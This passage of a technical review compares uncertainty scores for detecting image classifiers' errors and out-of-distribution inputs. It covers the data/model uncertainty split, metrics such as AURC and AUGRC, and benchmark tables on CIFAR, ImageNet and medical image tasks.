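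Mutual information was often not the best score for detecting the corrupted images, even among scores computed from the same predictions. An ensemble with a shared trunk and several heads did no better than an ordinary network when the researchers replaced its best score with the estimates from the entropy split.

Two unrelated scores, the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary network, separated data uncertainty from model uncertainty better than the entropy formulas did. Their rank correlation was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest combining specialized scores, much as DDU combines feature density with softmax entropy.

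However, low correlation may be the wrong goal. According to Toure and Stephens's *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong et al., first posted in 2024) proves that valid estimates of the two uncertainties are necessarily correlated. Its criterion is orthogonality, which means roughly that each estimate should respond only to its own source of uncertainty, and no current method fully meets it. The proof weakens the case against the entropy formulas, but two scores with a rank correlation of 0.99 still put inputs in almost the same order, so a user gains little from having both.

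### Is the two-way split well defined?

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers have in mind. "Data uncertainty" alone has stood for four of them: randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after training on unlimited data, and the expected entropy of its current predictions. These coincide in special cases but generally differ. In the CIFAR-10 table above, for example, the expected entropy fell while the randomness in the test data stayed the same.

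They propose starting from a decision and a loss that measures how bad each outcome is. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss achievable by acting on the model's predictive distribution. This gives the variance when predicting a number with squared error, and the entropy when predicting probabilities with logarithmic loss.

The same rule gives a measure for error detection. Suppose the decision is to name one class, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best choice is the most probable class, and its expected loss is 1 minus the MSP of the averaged prediction. This measure does not depend on how the total uncertainty is split between data and model uncertainty.

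Bickford Smith and colleagues still allow uncertainty to be split into a reducible and an irreducible part. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty after unlimited new data, and the irreducible part is what remains. Both depend on the loss, the learning method and the kind of data collected. A million more summer photographs of forests may not help a network recognize a forest under snow. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help.

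If mutual information is read as an estimate of the reducible part, its low value of 0.28 bits for complete ignorance makes more sense. The entropy starts at 1 bit. It stays there if θ is 0.5, because no amount of data makes the label predictable, and eventually falls to zero if θ is 0 or 1. The average reduction over all values of θ, taken as equally plausible, is 0.28 bits. This is a reasonable expectation before seeing any data, but it can be far off for any particular kind of picture. The objection by Wimmer and colleagues therefore applies more to mutual information as a measure of ignorance than as a forecast of what the model can still learn.

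Even the link between model uncertainty and reducibility remains in dispute, as the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) indicates.

### Uncertainty about each class

Another response to the problems with the entropy formulas is to measure uncertainty separately for each class. Sale and colleagues turn a classification into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is it a cat?". If Θ_k is the probability that a randomly chosen ensemble member gives to class k, and p̄_k is its average, then

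p̄_k(1 − p̄_k) = E[Θ_k(1 − Θ_k)] + Var(Θ_k).

The left side is the total uncertainty about class k, and the terms on the right are data and model uncertainty. Summing over all classes gives the same split that Abe and colleagues used to study disagreement in ensembles.

Variance has the second property that mutual information lacks. It is 0.0133 for both ranges of width 0.4, wherever they lie. But it still isn't highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.083 when every value of θ is equally plausible and 0.25 when θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

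The new variance-based measures worked about as well for detection as the entropy-based ones. With ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, rejecting the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy about as much with the variance-based total as with predictive entropy. For detecting images of house numbers as unknown, the AUROC was 0.761 with the summed variance and 0.760 with mutual information.

This lets a user see which class is in doubt. In one body scan, the model uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. Sale and colleagues suggest that an expert could then label more examples of only those two diseases. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a handwritten digit for which more images of 2s and 6s would help, while the estimate for 4 is already good. These examples do not test whether the extra labels improve the classifier.

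Toure and Stephens object that variance hides disagreement about rare classes. The variance of a probability with mean p̄_k cannot exceed p̄_k(1 − p̄_k), so for a class with an average probability of 0.01 it stays below 0.01 however much the predictions differ. They divide by the mean:

C_k = Var(Θ_k) / (2p̄_k).

A variance of 0.0004 then contributes 0.01 for a class with an average probability of 0.02, but only 0.0004 for a class with an average of 0.5. The formula comes from a quadratic approximation to the entropy, and the sum of C_k over all classes approximates the mutual information. The approximation can be poor for a rare class when a few predictions give it a much higher probability than the rest, so the paper also provides a check for such cases. Dividing by the mean also makes the measure depend on where the range of probabilities lies, which variance alone does not.

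### Does separation lead to better decisions?

The clearest benefit is in active learning, the choice of examples for people to label. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing examples by mutual information produced better classifiers than choosing them by predictive entropy, even though mutual information tended to be the worse estimate of how far the uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information better estimates how much the model will learn from the next few labels, which matters more when choosing examples. Predictive entropy is also high for examples that stay ambiguous no matter how many labels people add.

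Some newer methods train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses different parameters for each. It trains the estimate of model uncertainty to match reducible prediction error and the estimate of data uncertainty to match label ambiguity. On five benchmarks, this made the estimates much less correlated without making the predictions worse.

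The names of these scores can be misleading, though. CUPID trains its *data*-uncertainty score on nearly the same target that this method uses for *model* uncertainty.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests using model and data uncertainty to decide which predicted concepts to correct. Its networks first predict concepts that people can understand, then use them to predict the class. The experiment replaced some predicted concepts with the true ones, choosing those with the highest model uncertainty, those with the highest data uncertainty, or a random selection. The two scores selected different concepts, and the difference in results was consistent across runs. Model uncertainty tracked the network's errors, while data uncertainty tracked human disagreement, but only on data sets with labels for that disagreement.

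*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) proposes checking whether the uncertainty estimate that theory recommends for a task beats the other. For example, data uncertainty should predict where annotators disagree better than model uncertainty does. This check is more useful to practitioners than the correlation between the two estimates, because it shows whether choosing the right one matters.

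Toure and Stephens come closest to testing error detection. They trained a Bayesian network on images from a pool of 39,970 eye photographs and drew 30 predictions per image. The images were sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, the higher two of which require treatment. The study measured risk as the share of images from those two grades, among those accepted rather than referred, that the network had placed in one of the lower two. Referring images by the model uncertainty about the higher grades made this risk, summarized over all levels of coverage, 34.7 per cent lower than referring them by mutual information and 56.2 per cent lower than referring them by variance.

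Part of this gain may come from focusing on the dangerous grades, since mutual information treats all grades alike. The average probability of the higher grades also focuses on them, without separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty. The two main comparisons do not show whether C_k would perform better than this average.

Toure and Stephens also added wrong labels to the training data, which should raise only data uncertainty. With Bayesian training of the whole network, the sum of C_k reacted less to these wrong labels than mutual information did, but both measures got worse when training started from a pretrained network. Across all their tasks, the quality of the posterior approximation affected the uncertainty estimates at least as much as the choice of measure did.

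## Comparing the methods on error detection, 2022 to 2026

Until 2022, readers could hardly tell from published results which score finds the most errors, because papers on different methods used different tests. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to four research communities that shared a goal but measured progress towards it differently.

| Community | Usual test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
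| Misclassification detection | AUROC for right against wrong predictions | Fair treatment of methods that change the classifier, since each then faces its own set of errors |
| OOD detection | AUROC for known against unknown inputs | Whether the classifier's predictions were right |
| Predictive uncertainty | Log-likelihood, Brier score, calibration | Scores that are not class probabilities, such as distances |
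| Selective classification | Selective risk at a chosen coverage, or AURC | Most kinds of distribution shift |

ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a 2018 method by DeVries and Taylor all learn a confidence score during training, but Jaeger and colleagues found no earlier comparison between them. ConfidNet predicts the true-class probability, DeepGamblers trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains a separate confidence output. Apart from a few studies, such as the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, earlier work also tested error detectors only on familiar inputs and OOD detectors only on new classes.

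### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical tasks. Three tasks used 28 × 28 pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells and slices of abdominal CT scans. The others used 26,684 chest X-rays, 780 breast ultrasound scans and a large collection of retina photographs from people with diabetes.

The scores were the maximum softmax probability (MSP), DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG, DUQ, the trust score, ConfidNet and an ensemble of three networks. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights reached during training and samples networks from it. All networks were trained with the same dropout rate, including the one used to compute the MSP. Some earlier studies had trained the baseline without dropout, so any advantage they found for Monte Carlo dropout could have come from the training rather than the score.

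No score consistently beat the MSP across the six tasks. Bernhardt and colleagues found the same result with two other architectures, though they left out the three methods that needed separate training. The ensemble raised accuracy on kidney cells from 66.3 to 68.2 per cent but did not consistently rank errors better. The trust score did badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in feature space. DUQ classified only 56 per cent of the ultrasound scans correctly, against 74 per cent for the ordinary network, because the researchers could not find settings that worked.

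Small test sets explain only some of the inconsistency. The ultrasound test set had about 156 scans, so the ordinary network made only about 40 errors on it. But the retina test set had 42,670 photographs, and each tiny-image task had more than 5,000 test images.

The AUROC was above 0.75 on every task, so every data set had detectable errors. But a threshold that accepted 80 per cent of the correct predictions also accepted a very high share of the errors on most tasks.

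### Six data sets and several kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues built a broader test, FD-Shifts, with AURC as the main metric. Its six data sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), tissue images from several hospitals (CAMELYON) and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes. The shifts included artificial corruption, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. For the new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the classifier's errors on images from known classes, so these tests measured only whether correct predictions scored higher than images from new classes.

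The CIFAR-100 results show the general pattern. The table gives AURC × 1,000, so lower is better. In the third column, the network learned groups of classes, with one class missing from each group. CNN is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network and score | Familiar | Unseen sub-classes | Corrupted | Unknown: CIFAR-10 | Unknown: house numbers | Unknown: Tiny ImageNet |
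|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MSP | 70.2 | 230 | 289 | 312 | 533 | 321 |
| CNN, MSP with dropout, 50 passes | 67.0 | 217 | 269 | 311 | 546 | 318 |
| CNN, ConfidNet | 72.7 | 232 | 290 | 321 | 552 | 285 |
| CNN, maximum logit | 87.6 | 233 | 312 | 318 | 544 | 270 |
| ViT, MSP | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 | 456 | 255 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 | 470 | 222 |

The softmax scores, with or without dropout, were best or close to best on familiar inputs and on every shift that left the classes unchanged. On new classes, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis score often did better. Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage vanishes when the new classes resemble the known ones, but in their table Mahalanobis still beat the MSP on CIFAR-10 images, scoring 219 against 238 (lower is better).

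On the tissue images, good results on familiar inputs could transfer poorly to other hospitals. With the convolutional network, DeepGamblers had the lowest, and therefore best, AURC of any score on familiar tissue, 4.08 against 10.1 for the MSP. On tissue from other hospitals, it did much worse than the MSP, with 218 against 143. ConfidNet beat the MSP on both tests, with 5.04 and 132, but did worse on the wildlife photographs, with 143 against 62.3. Dropout's results were equally uneven. With the vision transformer, averaging 50 dropout passes raised the AURC on other hospitals' tissue from 62.5 to 304. Results on this data set varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs of the convolutional network instead of the usual five.

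They also found that the usual 32-bit computation of the MSP rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1. A top class that leads all others by 18 logits and one that leads by 25 both get an MSP of 1, so the score cannot rank them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 and cut the AURC from 3.5 to 0.95. This improvement is larger than most differences between published methods, so a new score can appear to beat the MSP only because of rounding in the MSP. Temperature scaling also reduces the problem.

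### When the classifiers differ in accuracy

In its original tests, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and some of the errors that ConfidNet detected were ones the dropout network did not make.

AUROC measures only how the remaining errors rank, so it cannot be used to weigh avoiding an error against detecting one. AURC reflects both. Dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 difference is tiny, but it reverses the published order.

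### How much should a confident error count?

Two years later, several of the same researchers criticised AURC, the metric they had recommended. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors.

Selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. If a system accepts only one prediction and it is wrong, the selective risk is 100 per cent, even if thousands of other cases went to a reviewer. Traub and colleagues instead use generalized risk, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage.

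For the ten predictions in the earlier risk-coverage table, the generalized risk is 0 up to a coverage of 50 per cent, 0.1 from 60 to 90 per cent, and 0.2 at full coverage. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.05 under them. At a coverage picked at random, about 5 per cent of all cases would on average be undetected errors.

A short argument connects this number to AUROC. A wrong prediction adds to the area in proportion to the share of cases that rank below it. On average, those cases include a fraction 1 − AUROC of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones. Therefore

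AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)².

For the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.1875 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.05, as before. Higher accuracy can outweigh poorer ranking. A classifier with 90 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014. One with 95 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.87 has an AUGRC of about 0.007, so it lets through roughly half as many errors despite ranking them less well.

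Moving the two errors to other places among the ten predictions shows where AURC and AUGRC disagree:

| Ranks of the errors (1 = most confident) | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10, as in the original list | 0.81 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.11 |

The last row has the worst AUROC but a much better AURC than the second row. All the rows have the same accuracy, so AURC can improve while the ranking, as measured by AUROC, gets worse. Traub and colleagues consider this a disqualifying flaw. They add that excess AURC, which subtracts the best achievable value, has the same flaw and still depends partly on accuracy.

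In tests of 13 scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the order of the methods on five of six data sets. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* contains a smaller example. On shifted images classified by EfficientNet-B4, the trust score has a better excess AURC than a score based on distance to the decision boundary (89.6 against 95.1, × 1,000; lower is better), but a worse AUGRC (160.6 against 159.6).

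Not everyone has switched from AURC to AUGRC. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) report the objection to AURC but keep it as a legitimate way to weight errors. They show that, with unlimited data, AURC equals the error rate with each error weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. These weights average 1 over all predictions, so AURC redistributes the risk without inflating it. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one more confident than 99 per cent of predictions has a weight of 4.6. AUGRC weights each error by G, which gives the same two errors weights of 0.5 and 0.99.

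This makes the choice between AURC and AUGRC depend on how the system is used, without refuting Traub and colleagues. If a system accepts only its most confident tenth of predictions, an error ranked near the top hurts it badly, and AURC penalizes that error heavily. There is less reason for so heavy a penalty when the system might run at any coverage. Traub and colleagues themselves consider selective risk informative once the threshold is fixed, for example to tell a patient how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. For a single classifier and test set, AUGRC puts confidence scores in the same order as AUROC, so its only advantage there is a more readable unit.

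### Known and unknown inputs in one test

A deployed classifier receives both difficult inputs from its known classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which belong to none of them. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that the system should reject OOD inputs and any known-class inputs that the classifier would mislabel, so confusing these two groups does no harm. The score must still separate correct from incorrect predictions on known classes, and ordinary OOD tests do not penalise it for failing to do so. An OOD score can therefore improve on its own test and still make the system worse.

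Xia and Bouganis propose Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), which combines a softmax score with information about the features that does not depend on the class. One version uses the magnitude of the feature vector, and another uses the part of the vector outside the directions in which training features vary most. They aim to lower the scores of unknown inputs without disturbing how right and wrong predictions are ranked. In their tests on convolutional networks, SIRC consistently matched or beat the softmax baseline, while existing out-of-distribution (OOD) scores did not do so consistently.

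Li and colleagues provide a wider check using the data sets of OpenOOD, a benchmark released in 2022 and expanded in 2023. It gives OOD researchers a common set of known and unknown images, and divides the unknown ones into near-OOD and far-OOD by how closely they resemble the known classes. For CIFAR-100, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. In OpenOOD's own tests, no method was best throughout, but those tests measured only how well scores separate known from unknown images.

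Li and colleagues instead counted both accepted errors and accepted unknown images as failures. These are the AURC values × 1,000 when a single score is used to decide which images to accept. The CIFAR-100 classifier was a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet classifier was DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
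| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Nearest neighbour | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| GradNorm | 322 | 519 | 532 | 454 |
| SIRC, MSP with feature size | 199 | 355 | 245 | 102 |

GradNorm beat the MSP at detecting unknown images in its original ImageNet tests but was far behind it here. Energy and nearest neighbours helped against far-OOD images on CIFAR-100 but did worse than the MSP everywhere else. SIRC came closest to what Xia and Bouganis claimed, with small gains over the MSP on the ResNet, but it did slightly worse than the MSP alone on the transformer. They had tested SIRC on convolutional networks, and the feature size of a transformer may carry different information.

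### Two scores and two thresholds

Li and colleagues keep the OOD score and the confidence score separate and give each its own threshold. They evaluate such systems with DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring.

DS-F1 is the highest F1 value that any pair of thresholds achieves, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly classified, and recall is the share of known inputs that are accepted and correctly classified.

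For the ten earlier predictions plus the bird that the network labels "cat" with confidence 0.97, the best threshold using the MSP alone is 0.60. The system then accepts the bird and nine known inputs, eight of which it classifies correctly. Precision and recall are both 0.8, so F1 is 0.80. If an OOD score rejects only the bird, precision rises to 8/9 and F1 to 0.84. The system still accepts the error with confidence 0.88, because that input is not out of distribution.

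DS-AURC measures performance over the whole range of thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds accept the same share of known inputs, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level of coverage. Adding a second score can never make the result worse, because one of the pairs always leaves it unused. This guarantee follows from the definition and does not extend to actual use, where the test labels needed to choose the best pair are not available.

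The gains over the MSP depended strongly on the kind of unknown image. The table gives DS-AURC × 1,000 with the MSP as the confidence score.

| Test | MSP for both decisions | With the best OOD score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 202 | 196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 368 | 313 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near | 241 | 226 | 6% |
| ImageNet, far | 98 | 77 | 21% |

Even these figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the best of more than a dozen OOD scores varies by test, and a user would have to choose one beforehand. In DS-F1, no second score improved a near-OOD result by more than 0.25 points on a 100-point scale.

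In one experiment, Li and colleagues did set the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images. They then tested the system on CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing an out-of-distribution score.

| Score | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, best thresholds for the test set |
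|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still improved on the MSP, but by 1.6 points instead of 4.7. The thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 were stricter than the best ones for digits, so the system rejected too many inputs. A user who cannot predict which unknown inputs will arrive should expect the smaller gain.

### Training the classifier differently

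The same paper presents SURE+, a training recipe meant to improve both decisions at once. It starts from SURE, an earlier recipe for error detection, and changes several parts:

- It trains on blended images and on images mixed with artificial patterns.
- It searches for flat minima, much as Zhu and colleagues had done for error detection.
- It averages the weights over the course of training, then recomputes the statistics that batch normalization uses.
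- It drops a special output layer and a ranking loss that SURE had used.

Switching to the new way of averaging weights raised the far-OOD DS-AURC on CIFAR-100 from 352 to 420, and recomputing the statistics lowered it to 356.

On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised the ResNet's accuracy from 77.3 to 81.7 per cent. With the MSP alone, DS-AURC fell from 202 to 173 in the near-OOD test and from 368 to 314 in the far-OOD test. Better training lowered DS-AURC much more than any second score had in the near-OOD test, and about as much in the far-OOD test. Part of this improvement must come from the model making fewer errors, which also lowers DS-AURC.

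The result was less clear for a large pretrained model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, on ImageNet. Compared with standard training, SURE+ raised accuracy from 86.9 to 88.5 per cent and lowered the near-OOD DS-AURC with the MSP from 168 to 156. Standard training with ReAct as a second score lowered it further, to 146. With ReAct, SURE+ reached 145, but training on blended images alone reached 141. In their table, simpler recipes also beat SURE+ on near-OOD images for several scores, although Li and colleagues describe SURE+ as the best recipe on both metrics. Near-OOD gains from a second score are not always small, since ReAct reduced the DS-AURC of the network with standard training by 13 per cent.

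### Pretrained networks and eye photographs

The ImageNet tests in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, where distance scores found errors less well than the MSP, covered 19 existing scores in all. Several of them need only the logits or adjust the activations. Their mean AUROC values on the same shifted images were:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
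| DOCTOR | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| ReAct | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.664 |
| SIRC, residual version | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |

ReAct is very useful as a second score for detecting unknown images, but it was much worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. This is the strongest argument for detecting unknown images and likely errors separately.

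Whether SIRC improves on the MSP depends on the metric. Its AUROC never exceeded the MSP's by more than 0.0002 in the table. By excess AURC, it was clearly better on EfficientNet-B4, with 83.1 against 87.5, so it must have removed some of the most confident errors without improving the overall ranking. In 385 tests across five networks, SIRC matched or beat the MSP 289 times by excess AURC and 215 times by AUROC, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.039. CANARY, which looks for unusual features within the predicted class, lost less often but also gained little.

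In 2026, Xu and Fan tested several methods on a glaucoma task with ResNet-18 networks, measuring how well they detected the classifier's errors and how well they flagged images from other sources. The results show that one score can behave differently on the two tasks. PAPILA and ACRIMA are other collections of glaucoma photographs, so their images are shifted inputs, while CIFAR-10 images are unknown inputs. IGRUE is an uncertainty score from 2024. All values are AUROCs.

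| Score | Errors | PAPILA | ACRIMA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-In | 0.815 | 0.328 | 0.363 | 0.620 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.768 | 0.733 | 0.869 | 0.887 |
| IGRUE | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.941 | 0.978 |
| Posterior network, model uncertainty | 0.559 | 0.577 | 0.685 | 0.773 |
| Evidential network | 0.503 | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.660 |

Rate-In detected errors better than the other scores in the table but was worse than chance at flagging data from the other glaucoma collections as out-of-distribution. Someone who chose a score by its out-of-distribution results would have picked IGRUE and missed many more misdiagnoses than with Rate-In.

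The evidential network's score was no better than chance at detecting errors on the glaucoma task, but the same method reached 0.837 on skin lesions, so a good result on one medical task is weak evidence about another.

The table below compares the main methods. "Shifted inputs" refers to finding errors on such inputs, not to noticing that they look unusual.

| Method | Cost beyond one ordinary network | Errors on familiar inputs | Errors on shifted inputs | Unknown inputs |
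|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | Hard to beat consistently | Best or near best in most tests | Often beaten, especially on far-OOD images |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout layers and repeated passes, often 10 to 50 | Some gains in AURC, no consistent gain in AUROC | Helps some networks, badly harms others | Mixed |
| Deep ensemble | Training and running several networks | More accurate, but no consistent gain in ranking | Good accuracy and calibration; few tests of ranking | Usually better than dropout, behind feature density on CIFAR-100 |
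| Last-layer Laplace | One fit after training | No consistent gain | Little direct evidence | Limits confidence far from the data; few gains shown on photographs |
| Last-layer gradients | Very little | About equal to the MSP on digits | Little direct evidence | GradNorm good on one ImageNet network, poor in mixed tests |
| ConfidNet | A small extra network to train | Much better on tissue, much worse on wildlife | Same pattern | Mixed |
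| Evidential and posterior networks | New output layer and training | From chance level to good, depending on the task | Little direct evidence | Good on some standard image sets, weak on eye photographs |
| Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours | Stored statistics or training features | Usually worse than the MSP | Usually worse, sometimes below chance | Often strong on far-OOD images |
| SIRC | Feature statistics from training data | Designed to preserve the softmax ranking | Close to the MSP, with occasional losses | Small gains on a ResNet, slight losses on a transformer |
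| CANARY | Stored training features | Gain depends on how weak the MSP is | Small gains, almost no losses | No test |
| MSP plus an OOD score | A second score and a second threshold | MSP ranking kept, but the OOD score may reject right answers | Little direct evidence | Larger gains on far-OOD than on near-OOD images in most tests |
| SURE+ | A new training recipe | More accurate classifier | Little direct evidence | Clear gains on CIFAR-100, mixed on near-OOD images for ImageNet |
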